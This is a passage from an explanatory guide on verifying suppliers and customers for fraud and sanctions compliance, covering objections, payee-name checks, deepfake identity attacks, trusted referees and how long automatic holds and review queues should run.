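The OTP banka case shows why even a correct objection should lead to an assessment. In 2017 a man identified in court papers as LH tried to pay a bill in his wife's name from her account at the Slovenian bank. The bank blocked the payment, citing measures that included compliance with restrictions from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which had LH on its sanctions list. In 2022 he asked the bank for a basic payment account of his own. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026), an employee told him the banking system did not allow it, and the bank gave him no written decision.

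The match was correct, but the bank's software treated it as stronger evidence than it was. No court had convicted LH of the offence for which he was listed, and neither the United Nations nor the EU nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment, *Sentencia del Tribunal de Justicia (Sala Cuarta)* (2026, in Spanish), adds that Slovenian prosecutors had closed their own case against him in 2015.

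Consumers who live legally in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, subject to the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. If a non-EU country has listed a customer, the bank must take the listing into account as a risk factor, but those rules don't require it to refuse the customer automatically. They require closer checks and an individual assessment of all the relevant factors. The bank may refuse only if this assessment shows that it can't manage the risk through measures proportionate to its nature and size, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Banking services* (2026) explains. The Court ruled on 11 June 2026, in case C-81/24, and the Slovenian court must now decide whether OTP banka made such an assessment.

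Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues (2026) point out in *European Court of Justice*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that the ruling covers only basic accounts for people acting outside their trade or business. It does not give Tarn Pumps a right to become anyone's supplier. But they also argue that a bank that relies on the listing alone in effect hands its decision to the country that wrote the list. Similarly, a buyer that refuses every company a data vendor marks in red in effect hands its decision to the vendor.

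The EU's own sanctions are different because the law forbids the buyer to pay a supplier without official permission once a person has confirmed that it is the company on an EU asset-freeze list. This applies however favourable the evidence about the supplier's products is, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the match is correct.

Refusing too quickly can also lead to legal disputes between businesses. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, an article by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes an English case, *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd*. Tonzip, a shipowner, refused to unload cargo for the Russian company Neftisa because screening alerts suggested a link to a sanctioned person. It argued that the contract's sanctions clause allowed this. The court found the refusal speculative. It saw no evidence that the sanctioned person controlled Neftisa in practice,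 and Tonzip had not properly considered documents on that point.

Leaving alerts open is no safer. The same article reports that the Dutch central bank fined the online bank Bunq €2.6 million in August 2025, partly for weak follow-up on monitoring alerts. Bunq has reportedly objected to the fine.

### How auditors deal with disagreement

Auditors face a similar problem when one member of a team doubts figures that the others accept. Under their professional standards, the team can't settle the matter by majority vote.

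Under ISQM 1, the international standard on quality management in audit firms, a firm must aim to ensure that staff bring differences of opinion to its attention and that it resolves them. These include differences between the audit team and the engagement quality reviewer, an experienced auditor from outside the team who evaluates the team's most important judgments.

ISA 220, the international standard on quality management in individual audits, requires the partner leading the audit to take responsibility for resolving any difference of opinion under the firm's procedures. The partner may not date the audit report until the difference is resolved. Of the three standards, this one has the most direct equivalent in onboarding, which is to withhold a supplier's approval while a serious finding remains open.

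AS 1215, the documentation standard of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires auditors to document disagreements about their final conclusions on significant matters and the basis for resolving them. A team member who still disagrees should document that too, so the team can resolve a disagreement without that person giving in.

None of the standards specifies what evidence is enough to resolve a disagreement. A senior partner could overrule a junior colleague and call the difference resolved, although the duty to document the basis makes this hard to defend without a stated reason. ISA 220 also leaves responsibility with the engagement partner, who may be on one side of the dispute. An audit can take months, but a buyer may have forty applications to process this week, so onboarding needs a lighter procedure. It also needs a more precise definition of what closes an objection.

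### From objection to closure

Before any objection arises, each check should return its result without receiving the others' results, and two reviewers on the same case should each record a finding before they talk. Software designers often break this rule by accident, for example by showing the reviewer "4 of 5 checks passed" when the case opens, or by giving a language model the fraud score before asking for its opinion. Both suggest an answer in advance. Keeping automated checks separate costs very little, but independent reviews by two people double the staff time, so most buyers will keep them for large contracts.

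The system should then store these first findings so that nobody can overwrite them. Reviewers may change their minds later, and often should, but they do so by adding a new entry with the reason. In Shu's results, the objections disappeared after a single second look, so a system that skips this step could lose them.

Next, someone has to write down what evidence would settle the objection. For Tarn Pumps, the question is whether the account holder is entitled to collect the company's payments. "Check the bank details" would be too vague. The evidence must be something an honest supplier can produce and a fraudster usually can't. The Rimasauskas forgeries showed that even a file full of documents can be almost useless as evidence. Suppose 90% of honest suppliers and 80% of fraudulent ones could send a convincing letter from the account holder. The letter's likelihood ratio would be about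 0.89, so it would reduce the chance of fraud only from 22% to 20%. The independent enquiry described earlier would reduce it to 1.5%.

A named person must also get the evidence and decide whether it answers the question. In a small company, this might be someone from finance who has not yet seen the file. It should not be someone who made the majority finding. The clerk who approved the registration documents has a reason to believe that the bank mismatch is harmless, and the purchasing manager who needs the pumps by Friday has an even stronger one. The objector isn't ideal either, because people tend to defend their own suspicions.

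The owner can close the objection in one of these ways:

| What the owner establishes | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is wrong or has an innocent explanation | The account belongs to the supplier's parent, and an independent source confirms that the parent collects its payments | Approval can go ahead |
| The finding is true and rules out approval | The real Tarn Pumps has never heard of the application | Refusal |
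| The finding is true but does not rule out approval | A director is on a foreign list that does not bind the buyer | An individual assessment, perhaps followed by approval with conditions |
| Nobody can obtain the evidence | The bank will not disclose the account holder, and the supplier has no other proof | A manager with authority over the risk decides, gives reasons, and leaves the finding marked as unresolved |

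The last row is needed because some questions have no available answer, and a rule that allows only "confirmed" or "refuted" will push staff to pick one. In these cases, the manager might ask for a different account, approve a small first order, or refuse.

Several common ways of closing an objection should not count. A pass on another check doesn't answer the objection unless that check bears on the same question. An expired deadline doesn't answer it, and neither does a note that reads "reviewed, OK". An objector who withdraws after learning that everyone else disagreed has supplied no new evidence. Rerunning the same check until it passes doesn't answer the objection either, unless someone can identify what went wrong the first time. If the objector still disagrees with a properly reasoned closure, the case can proceed with the disagreement on file, as it would under AS 1215.

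Some risk remains after an objection is closed. With a 1.5% chance of fraud and €20,000 at stake, the expected loss is still about €290, so a second independent confirmation that costs €40 may be worthwhile.

Closed cases also show which checks deserve this effort. If a buyer investigates 200 lone objections from one check and finds no fraud, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of such objections are right. When reviewers are scarce and the limit is 2%, that is low enough to stop sending these objections to a person. When a review costs only €40 and the limit is 0.2%, the buyer would need about 1,500 objections without a single fraud before it could stop.

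## What to do when an identity cannot be verified

An identity is unverified when a check failed, gave an unclear result or never ran. This happens with fraudsters, but also with new companies, foreign firms and people without a passport. The next step depends on which part of the identity is in doubt and why, so the software has to record both.

### Four questions about one supplier

"Is this supplier genuine?" combines several questions, and a buyer can get a different answer to each.

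| Question | Usual evidence | What may still be wrong if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company exist? | Company register | The applicant may have borrowed a real company's details |
| Who owns it? | Ownership register, shareholder documents | The declared owner may be holding the shares for someone else |
| Is this person authorised to act for it? | List of directors, power of attorney, a call to the company | A fraudster may control a real director's email account |
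| Does the bank account belong to it? | The bank's payee-name check, a call to the company | The account may belong to another company with the same name |

Rimasauskas could have passed on all four questions, because each answer would have been about his own company instead of the manufacturer he was impersonating. A buyer therefore has to ask all four about the same company, identified by its country and registration number as well as its name.

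Article 20(1) of the EU's Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation requires a bank to make several separate checks. The bank must verify the customer's identity and take reasonable measures to verify the beneficial owners. If someone claims to act for the customer, the bank must verify both that person's identity and their authority to do so.

### Verified, contradicted, inconclusive or not checked

Each question can have four results. Here they are for the bank account of Tarn Pumps, the invented supplier from the earlier example.

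| Result | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The bank's records show Tarn Pumps Ltd as the holder | Continue with the other questions |
| Contradicted | The records show an unrelated person | Stop payments to the account and investigate |
| Inconclusive | The records show "Tarn Pump Services" | Get better evidence |
| Not checked | The supplier's bank did not respond | Retry, or use another method |

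A system that records only pass or fail has to record the last two results as one or the other, and either choice is misleading. Early results from Luxembourg show how many cases this can affect. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the country's bankers' association, ABBL, reports that 60% of payee-name checks produced a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match. Verification was not possible in the other 7%.

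Some payment services treat three of those results alike. Convera's *Verification of Payee (VoP)*, a payment company's guide for its customers, explains that payments submitted by file proceed automatically after a match, a close match or a "verification not possible". A company with Luxembourg's mix of results that recorded every such payment as a pass would have an 86% pass rate, but 30% of those passes would lack a full match. If it instead recorded anything less than a full match as a failure, it would fail 40% of its payments, most of them probably honest.

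The reason an identity could not be verified also matters. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes between applicants who lack the required evidence, services that are unavailable, and mistakes such as a blurred photograph. A second attempt may solve the last two problems but won't help an applicant who lacks the evidence. If the system stores these reasons, a register outage appears as a rise in "not checked" results. If it stores only pass or fail, the outage either looks like a rise in fraud or doesn't appear in the results.

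### Company and ownership registers

Company registers have traditionally recorded what companies file without checking much of it, but the UK has begun to change this. Since 18 November 2025, its register, Companies House, has required new directors to verify their identity. People with significant control, the UK's near-equivalent of beneficial owners, must also verify theirs. Existing directors have up to a year to verify, with timing linked to their company's annual filing, so a director who has not yet done so is not necessarily avoiding the check.

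The new rule makes it harder to invent a director or to register a stranger as one. It doesn't prove that the company trades, that the declared owner is the real one, or that the person emailing the buyer is the director listed in the register.

Ownership is harder to check. In the EU, the Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022, so a buyer may have to show a legitimate interest before it can search one. Banks have access, but under the Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation they can't rely on the register alone. They must verify the owner from documents or other reliable sources and then consult the register. They generally have 14 days to report any discrepancy between the two.

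From July 2027, the same regulation will also help public buyers by requiring non-EU companies that win public contracts to file their ownership details in an EU country's register before signing.

The United States has moved the other way. The Treasury had expected about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 its financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, exempted every company created in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. This had little direct effect on ordinary buyers, who never had access to the database. But a buyer can't assume that a private American supplier has declared its owners to the federal government. If the only evidence is the supplier's own statement, the right entry for ownership is "not checked".

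If a bank has exhausted all possible means of identifying a company's beneficial owner, the EU regulation requires it to record that it identified none, note the difficulties it met, and verify the identities of the company's senior managers instead. A buyer can do the same with very little extra work. The usual shortcut of entering the managing director as the owner creates a false record.

### Who may act for the company

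A company register usually lists the directors, but most messages from a supplier come from its sales or accounts staff. The contract can name the people who may change payment details, and a power of attorney can give authority to someone outside the company. Mondaq's *2026 AML/CFT Consultations* (2026) notes that the February 2026 draft of the EU's due-diligence standards mentioned such documents as evidence of a representative's powers. A document showing that Maria Lund has authority doesn't confirm that she sent it.

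The best simple test is to call the company on a number that did not come from the person making the request, such as one from the signed contract or an official register. The employee should ask the contact to read out the new account number, because a contact who is asked "Can you confirm that it ends in 4471?" may say yes without checking.

Calling the supplier to confirm a change of bank account can fail too. A fraudster may first ask the buyer to update the supplier's phone number, then request the account change a month later. The buyer should therefore protect contact details as carefully as bank details, and call a number that was on file before the first suspicious message. A call also gives no protection against a dishonest employee at the supplier. A buyer can test how well its own staff handle change requests by sending them fake ones.

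A supplier may also let a software agent fill in forms or follow up on invoices. The EU rule on representatives refers to any "person" who claims to act for a customer and does not mention software, so a bank contacted by an agent still has to identify the person or company behind it. An ordinary buyer should do the same and ask that person what the agent may do, because an agent's claim to have authority is no better evidence than the same claim in an email.

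### Document and face checks

Online identity checks usually ask for a photograph of an identity document and a live image of the applicant's face. Software then tests whether the document is authentic, the face matches the photograph, and a live person is in front of the camera. NIST sets a maximum error rate for each test. These limits are requirements and don't show how well any particular service performs.

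| Test | Error | NIST's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Accepts a fraudulent document | 10% |
| Document | Rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Face comparison | Matches the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face comparison | Fails to match the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Live person | Accepts an impostor's spoof, such as a mask | Below 7% |

A service that meets these limits could still reject 109 of 1,000 honest applicants. The document test could reject 100, and the face comparison could reject 9 of the remaining 900.

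The strict limit on false face matches can also make the service seem more secure than it is. If a fraudster forges a passport with his own photograph, his face will match it. Only the document test and any look-up of the passport's details can stop him, and the document test may accept one forgery in ten. If he submits ten different forgeries, each with an independent 10% chance, he has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The service should therefore limit attempts and look for repeated attempts from the same device, even under different names.

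An impostor who uses somebody else's genuine passport will pass the document test, so he has to defeat the face comparison and the live-person test.

### Deepfakes

Generative AI gives fraudsters another way to defeat those tests. NIST describes attacks in which someone creates or alters an image or video and inserts it between the camera and the software that examines it. Comparing the face in the video with the photo on the document does not prevent the attack, because the fraudster can make the fake face match. NIST considers every type of remote identity check vulnerable in some way, including a video interview with trained staff.

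Live-person tests make the attack harder, but NIST does not consider them sufficient. The 7% error limit applies only to spoofs shown to the camera, not to video that bypasses it.

A service that follows NIST's guidelines must look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered device and check the media it receives for manipulation. It must test its analysis software on genuine and forged media, record how many forgeries the software missed, and share the results on request with organisations that rely on the service. NIST does not limit how many forgeries the software may miss, so a company buying an identity service should ask for the test results. It should also ask for the date and type of the forgeries, because a high detection rate may not hold for forgeries made with newer tools.

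NIST requires live video interviewers to introduce random prompts, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between the camera and their face. It also requires training in warning signs such as delays or mismatched skin tones. For the highest level of assurance, it requires applicants to attend in person.

The same weakness affects payments. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was a deepfake. Recognising a colleague on screen is weak evidence of identity if the person asking for the money also arranged the call. Phoning the finance chief on a number from the staff directory would have been a better check.

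### Payee-name checks

A payee-name check tests whether the name and account number on a payment belong together. Payment providers in the euro area have had to offer the EU's version, Verification of Payee, since 9 October 2025. The payer's bank sends the details to the payee's bank, which should answer within five seconds. PKO Bank Polski's *Safer euro payments* (2026) explains that the payee's bank reports a close match if the names differ only slightly, for example in punctuation or word order, and gives the payer's bank the account holder's full name. The payer then decides whether to go ahead.

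The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) reports 2,768 payment providers in the scheme in April 2026. The council's *Minutes of the 7 May 2026 RVM MSG* (2026) report almost 1 billion checks in March.

Published match rates vary. In Luxembourg, full and close matches together made up 79% of results. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* cites a similar figure for France, 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month. LUXHUB, which runs a checking platform, reports more than 90% since December 2025 in *VOP User Group 7 EPC scheme PVP updates* and attributes this to better customer data and adjustments to its matching rules. Better data makes the check more reliable, but looser rules can raise the match rate while making it easier for a fraudster to get a match.

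Nobody has reported how many of the accounts belonged to fraudsters, so none of these figures is an error rate. If 1 payment in 1,000 went to a fraudster and every such payment returned "no match", then at Luxembourg's 14% rate only 1 in 140 "no match" results would involve fraud.

Some evidence suggests that people act on the warnings. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes a February 2026 survey in which 68% of Latvia's population had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. These answers are impressions, and incorrect transfers can result from typing errors as well as fraud.

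Innocent mismatches are common among companies. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists trading names, branch names and long names cut short by a payment system among the causes. It also lists collection accounts, where the check may cover the main account holder but not the business for which that holder collects payments. The European Payments Council is considering a change that would return a company's trading names with the result, but the new version of the scheme is not due before November 2027.

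The check may also fail to run. According to the European Payments Council, about two-thirds of providers had trouble reaching the other bank in fewer than 3% of requests. The rate was above 5% for 59 providers, and 408 had not reported a rate.

A buyer also has to avoid some mistakes of its own:

- The check uses whatever name the payer enters. If a clerk copies the name from a fraudulent email, a match shows only that the fraudster knows the name on his own account. The clerk should use the name in the buyer's supplier record.
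- A close match may be a different company. PKO treats differences in legal form, such as GmbH or s.r.o., as minor. Under that rule, a Latvian company that shares a foreign manufacturer's name could return a close match.
- Businesses may opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, which is how many of them pay suppliers. A finance team may believe that its bank checks every invoice when it checks none.

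### What the rules require when verification fails

NIST requires identity services to document how they handle errors and exceptions. It also recommends a trusted referee, a trained person who can decide a case when the applicant can't complete the normal process. *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, NIST's slides on the new edition, summarises this as a requirement that services handle exceptions but have flexibility in how they do it.

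If an applicant recently married and her passport still shows her former name, the referee must look at evidence that supports the new name, such as a marriage certificate. If no authoritative record is available, the referee may compare several documents with the strongest one. The service must then record why it used a referee, who the referee was, what evidence the applicant presented, and what the referee decided. A refusal must have a reason, and applicants must have an easy way to complain.

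Some services search a whole database of faces to find people who have enrolled under another name. NIST requires a person to review an apparent match before the service turns the applicant away, because the search may have found the applicant's twin.

The EU's Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation is stricter. Under Article 21, a bank that cannot complete customer due diligence must not start the relationship or carry out the transaction. It must also end any existing relationship, consider reporting a suspicion to the authorities, and keep records of its decisions and reasons, including when it refuses. A trusted referee could help the bank obtain other acceptable evidence but could not waive the duty. Article 76(5) separately requires meaningful human intervention in the decision to refuse.

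Before that point, the regulation allows the bank to finish verification while it sets up the relationship, if the risk is low and this is necessary to avoid interrupting normal business. The bank may also open an account early if safeguards prevent any transactions until it has verified the customer and the beneficial owners. "Not checked" can therefore lead to an account that the customer can't use yet, rather than a refusal.

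On 1 October 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) announced final drafts of more detailed standards and sent them to the European Commission for adoption, according to the National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*. The standards should apply six months after they enter into force. If they enter into force after 10 January 2027, they will start to apply later than the regulation itself, which applies from 10 July 2027. Mondaq's *AMLA Finalises Three Sets Of Regulatory Technical Standards* adds that the due-diligence standard includes transitional periods for existing customers.

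According to Biometric Update's *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR*, the final draft of the standards accepts passports, national identity cards, equivalent documents and secure electronic identification. If a customer can use none of these, the firm may verify them by another digital method, but only case by case and with a justification. A bank that used the alternative for every customer because it was cheaper would not meet that condition.

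These rules bind different organisations:

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they mean for an ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | US federal agencies and the identity services they use | A model for handling exceptions |
| EU Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation | Banks and other regulated firms, from 10 July 2027; national anti-money-laundering laws apply until then | A model for separating the questions and keeping records |
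| Verification of Payee | Payment providers in the euro area | A service it can use, while it still decides whether to pay |

NIST says the guidelines cover people who use government information systems over networks. A manufacturer can adopt them for its suppliers but doesn't have to.

### A new bank account on the day before payment

Suppose the manufacturer approved Tarn Pumps two years ago and has paid it without trouble ever since. On Tuesday afternoon, the supplier's usual contact emails to say that the company has changed banks and asks the manufacturer to pay a €180,000 invoice, due on Wednesday, into the new account. The payee check returns a close match.

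The manufacturer verified the company and its ownership two years ago. It has not confirmed the contact's authority to change the account, because anyone who controls the contact's mailbox could have sent the email. The evidence of who owns the new account is inconclusive.

A close match is only slightly reassuring. Suppose that 2% of emailed account changes are fraudulent, and that 19% of legitimate changes and 10% of fraudulent ones return a close match. A close match then lowers the chance of fraud from 2% to about 1.1%, so the expected loss from paying immediately is about €1,900. Paying a day late would cost about €49 in interest at 10% a year, plus perhaps €40 in fixed compensation. The delay is usually worth it, even if it annoys the supplier.

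The finance team should take these steps:

1. Keep the old account on file and block payments to the new one. Do not reply to the email or call a number in it.
2. Repeat the payee check with the exact registered name from the supplier record, and compare the account holder's name with the company register. "Tarn Pumps Limited" instead of "Tarn Pumps Ltd" is harmless. "Tarn Pumps SIA" is a Latvian company and needs an explanation.
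3. Call the supplier on the number in the original contract and ask for the new account number.
4. Establish that the person on the phone may change payment details. A director or a contact named in the contract would do, but a receptionist who has heard about the new bank would not. Because someone may have taken over the usual contact's mailbox, it is safer to speak to somebody else as well.
5. Have a second employee compare the evidence and change the record. The employee who took the request should not be able to do both.
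6. Write to the addresses that were already on file, giving a number to call if the supplier did not request the change. NIST requires a similar notice after an identity check, so that the real person can object.

The result determines what the team may do and who decides:

| Situation at the payment deadline | Permitted outcome | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised contact confirms the account, and the different name has an innocent explanation | Pay the new account | The second finance employee |
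| An authorised contact says that the old account still works | Pay the old account and finish checking the new one later | The second finance employee |
| Nobody suitable answers | Pay late | The head of accounts payable |
| An authorised contact confirms the account, but nobody can explain the different name | Pay late, or make an exception for this payment only | The finance director, in writing |
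| The supplier denies the request, or the account belongs to an unrelated company | Refuse the change, and warn the supplier and the bank | Nobody may grant an exception |

For the second row, the contact should confirm that the supplier has not sold the invoice to a finance company. If it has, paying the old account may not settle the debt.

The finance director may accept an unexplained name but may not skip the call, because it is the only way to check that the supplier sent the request. The purchasing manager who needs the pumps should not grant the exception. A fraudster may forge an exception, so the clerk should confirm an urgent message from the finance director in person or by calling a known number. In a firm too small to have a finance director, the owner can decide after someone else has made the call.

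If the team pays the new account, it should use an ordinary transfer, because an instant one leaves almost no time for a recall. A €1 test payment adds useful evidence only if the contact on the known number confirms its arrival, since a fraudster could confirm it by email.

### Honest applicants without the usual proof

Every identity rule turns away some honest people, and it affects some groups more than others. NIST lists people with disabilities, homeless people, victims of identity theft, and people without a bank account among those who may need a trusted referee. It also limits how much more often face recognition may fail for one group than for applicants overall, though this does not help people who have no document to compare their face with. If the software fails to match 0.6% of all genuine applicants, its failure rate for any one group by sex, age or skin tone may not exceed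 0.75%.

Names can fail to match even when the documents are in order. The Russian surname Щербаков becomes Shcherbakov in English, Schtscherbakow in German and Chtcherbakov in French, so one director may appear under three spellings. In the EU's payee checks, banks can rely only on Latin characters unless they have agreed otherwise. The European Payments Council's minutes record that three operators asked for changes to the rules on special characters, and that its working group could not agree on an answer.

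The Anti-Money-Laundering Regulation lets a bank ask the customer for more information instead of reporting a discrepancy in an ownership register, if the discrepancy is only a typing error or a different transliteration. A buyer can likewise compare the name in its original script, the date of birth or the registration number before treating a difference in spelling as a contradiction.

Some identity requirements exclude people whose circumstances the standard form doesn't cover. In *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (May 2026), the European Banking Federation asked for a pragmatic approach to place of birth and multiple nationalities. It also asked that banks not have to re-verify customers whose identity they had already properly established. The federation represents banks, which would save money under looser rules, but customers with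 unusual documents would also benefit.

Small foreign suppliers have similar difficulties. A family firm may be in a country with a closed ownership register, use a bank outside the payee-check scheme, and have no credit record that a data vendor can find. All of its results may then be "not checked". These results are not evidence of fraud, and a buyer that refuses the firm because of them is penalising it for its country's record-keeping.

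Offering rejected applicants a second route is often cheaper than refusing them. A service at NIST's limits might reject 109 of 1,000 honest applicants. If another 10 applicants use forged documents and the service catches 9 of them, refusing all 118 would cost €218,000, at the earlier figure of €2,000 for each wrongful refusal. If a referee instead reviews all 118 at €40 each, misses 15% of the frauds at a cost of €20,000 each, and wrongly refuses 3% of the honest applicants, the total cost would be about €38,000.

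The main argument against such a route is that fraudsters will learn about it and choose it. In this example, each additional fraudster who reached the referee would cost about €3,040 on average, so using the referee would remain cheaper until about 59 more fraudsters did so. NIST addresses the problem by requiring every route to provide comparable assurance overall. It allows someone who knows the applicant to vouch for them as an "applicant reference", but the service must verify that person's identity to at least the same standard as the applicant's.

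An ordinary buyer has further options, because it can limit what it stands to lose. For a foreign supplier that it can't fully verify, it could:

- speak to an existing customer of the supplier, after checking independently that the customer is real
- ask a local lawyer or notary to confirm the company's registration and the signatory's authority
- start with a small order and pay after delivery
- use a letter of credit, under which a bank pays only against agreed documents

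Paying after delivery protects the buyer against a supplier that sends nothing, but not against an impostor who diverts payment for goods that a real supplier has delivered, as Rimasauskas did. The buyer should therefore verify the bank account even if it relaxes other checks.

If the buyer refuses, it should tell the applicant what it could not confirm and what evidence would resolve the problem. "We could not confirm that you may sign for the company" identifies the problem without revealing much to a fraudster about the other checks.

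## What happens to a case while it waits for review

When a case goes to a reviewer, the organisation has to decide what the supplier or customer may do in the meantime. In the Tarn Pumps example, the finance team blocked payments to the new bank account but still allowed them to the old one. It could also have stopped all business with the supplier, or paid the invoice and investigated afterwards.

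### Four ways to treat a waiting case

An organisation can hold everything, hold only the risky action, approve with limits, or proceed and check later. The table shows these choices for a new supplier whose owner nobody has verified, an urgent invoice with new bank details, and a marketplace seller suspected of selling goods that don't exist.

| | New supplier | Urgent invoice | Marketplace seller |
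|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | No orders or payments | No payments to this supplier | No sales or payouts |
| Hold only the risky action | Orders go ahead, but payments wait | Only the payment to the new account waits | Sales continue, but the platform keeps the proceeds |
| Approve with limits | Small orders, paid after delivery | Part payment to the new account | A cap on daily sales and payouts |
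| Proceed and check later | Full approval, then a check | Pay now, then call the supplier | No restriction until someone has looked |

It is usually best to block only what the organisation could not undo. For the new supplier, that means blocking payment. If invoices fall due 30 days after delivery, the reviewer can use those 30 days without delaying payment. The supplier should know about the block before it ships any goods, because otherwise it is unknowingly giving credit to a buyer that may refuse to pay. A possible match on an EU asset-freeze list calls for a full hold, since the buyer should not take on a debt that the law may forbid it to pay.

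While the urgent invoice waits for review, the supplier goes unpaid and the buyer may owe interest. Paying before the review makes sense only if the sum is small. With the earlier 1.1% chance of fraud, paying a €300 invoice immediately risks about €3 on average, much less than the €40 a review costs. For Tarn Pumps's €180,000 invoice, waiting was cheaper. A part payment to the new account only reduces the possible loss.

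The marketplace seller bears nearly all the loss from a delay. The platform loses only its commission, so it has little financial reason to hurry. If it holds the seller's proceeds during the review instead of suspending the account, an honest seller can keep trading, and the platform can refund customers if the suspicion is correct. This works badly if the seller needs the proceeds to buy stock, and worse if the goods could injure someone. A full suspension is reasonable for suspected counterfeit medicine, because a refund doesn't undo the harm.

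### When a hold is itself a decision

The Dutch regulator did not regard Uber's temporary fraud suspensions as just a pause before the real decision, though an organisation may think of a hold that way. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that drivers lost their income through Uber "from one moment to the next" and that a human should have looked first, as PPC Land reports. Uber replied that the suspensions were usually brief, according to Sterling.

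The reply is partly persuasive, because Article 22 covers only significant effects and a ten-minute suspension costs a driver very little. But even if suspensions are "usually brief", some could last for days, and drivers start losing income immediately. Uber acknowledges in its *Colorado deactivation policy* (2026) that losing access "even temporarily, can be disruptive". The case does not settle how the law treats a suspension that a person reviews within the hour.

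ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports the account of a driver named Knowles, who says Uber deactivated her for fake documentation after twice rejecting a temporary licence from the Secretary of State's website. Staff told her that an AI system had flagged the licence and that an appeal would take 24 to 72 hours. If her account is right, an honest driver could lose three days' income during the appeal, while Uber would lose almost nothing.

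The length of a hold is a poor test of how serious it is on its own, because two days matter far more to someone who depends on a single app than to a photographer with forty clients.

### What a defensible automatic hold needs

The first requirement is a short time limit. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is correct, L the loss that the hold prevents, and d the daily cost to an honest person. The hold prevents more harm than it causes only if its length in days is below:

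pL / ((1 − p)d)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a seller is fraudulent and would take €3,000 from customers. If a full suspension costs an honest seller €200 a day, the limit is 1.7 days. Holding only the proceeds of the suspicious sales, at a cost of €20 a day, gives the reviewer about 17 days. A platform that counts only its own losses will set the daily cost d close to zero and conclude that it can wait almost indefinitely, so it has to estimate the seller's loss as well.

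Where the law permits, the person also needs to be told what the hold blocks, when it ends and what evidence would lift it. This notice can come after the hold begins. According to Uber's *Deactivation review*, the company aims to tell drivers the reason for a temporary hold and any action they need to take, but it sometimes removes access without warning, for example after a finding of fraud. Once the hold is in place, a fraudster can no longer respond to the notice by emptying the account, so there is much less reason to withhold it.

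A person with authority to lift the hold should then review it promptly, even if nobody complains. The affected person must be able to send that reviewer evidence while the hold is in place. Resubmitting the same licence to the same software, as Knowles says she did, is not a way to contest the result.

These safeguards make it easier to argue that a hold complies with Article 22, but compliance isn't certain while Uber's appeal is undecided. They won't be enough for drivers and couriers in the EU once the Platform Work Directive's rule applies, because a person must then decide whether to suspend them. The software could still alert someone on duty, who could decide within minutes.

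### Why queues grow abruptly

Whether reviewers can meet a time limit depends on how much spare capacity they have. In the simplest model of a queue, a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and the average time from arrival to decision, in days, is:

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The share of cases still open after t days is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t), where capacity and arrivals are both in cases per day. For example, a team that can decide 66 cases in an eight-hour working day has a capacity of 66.

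| Arrivals per day | Capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Still open after one working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 30 minutes | Almost none |
| 60 | 91% | One sixth of a day, or 80 minutes | 0.25% |
| 63 | 95% | One third of a day, or 2 hours 40 minutes | 5% |
| 65 | 98% | One day | 37% |
| 66 or more | 100% or more | No stable average | The backlog has no upper limit |

Going from 60 to 65 arrivals a day adds only 8% to the workload but makes the average time six times as long. The team can clear a backlog only with its spare capacity, which falls from six cases a day to one. If a bad week leaves 30 extra cases, the team needs about five days to catch up at 60 arrivals a day and about 30 days at 65.

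A small increase in capacity has an equally large effect. When 65 cases arrive a day, a team that can decide 67 a day instead of 66 halves the average time. Sending slightly fewer cases to review has the same effect, which is a reason to revisit the thresholds before the queue is full.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random around a constant average, and that many reviews are short and a few are long. Real invoices bunch at the end of the month, and fraud attempts often come in waves, so real waits can be longer. The model also leaves out nights, weekends, sick leave, priority cases and the days a reviewer spends waiting for a supplier to reply. It treats several reviewers as one fast reviewer, although this makes little difference when all of them are busy.

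The averages are also long-run figures. A team that starts with no backlog and receives 65 cases a day could take months to reach an average of one day, so a manager may see nothing wrong at first. Reviewers may also hurry when the queue grows, which keeps the wait down but makes their reviews less accurate. The model is useful for choosing how much spare capacity to keep, but it can't predict how long a case will take on a particular day.

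### When nobody decides before the deadline

The software needs an instruction for cases that are still open at the deadline. If it approves them, a fraudster could get applications accepted without review by submitting dozens of doubtful ones at once to create a backlog. If it refuses them, it will turn away honest applicants because there were too few staff to review their cases in time.

Suppose 100 supplier applications expire, each with a 9% chance of fraud, like Tarn Pumps in the simplest calculation. At the costs used earlier, approving them all would cost €180,000 in fraud, and refusing them all would cost €182,000 in wrongful refusals. Reviewing them all would cost about €36,000, even with a reviewer who misses 15% of frauds and wrongly refuses 3% of honest suppliers. Automatically approving or refusing expired cases also hides the shortage of reviewers, because those cases leave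 the queue and the backlog looks short.

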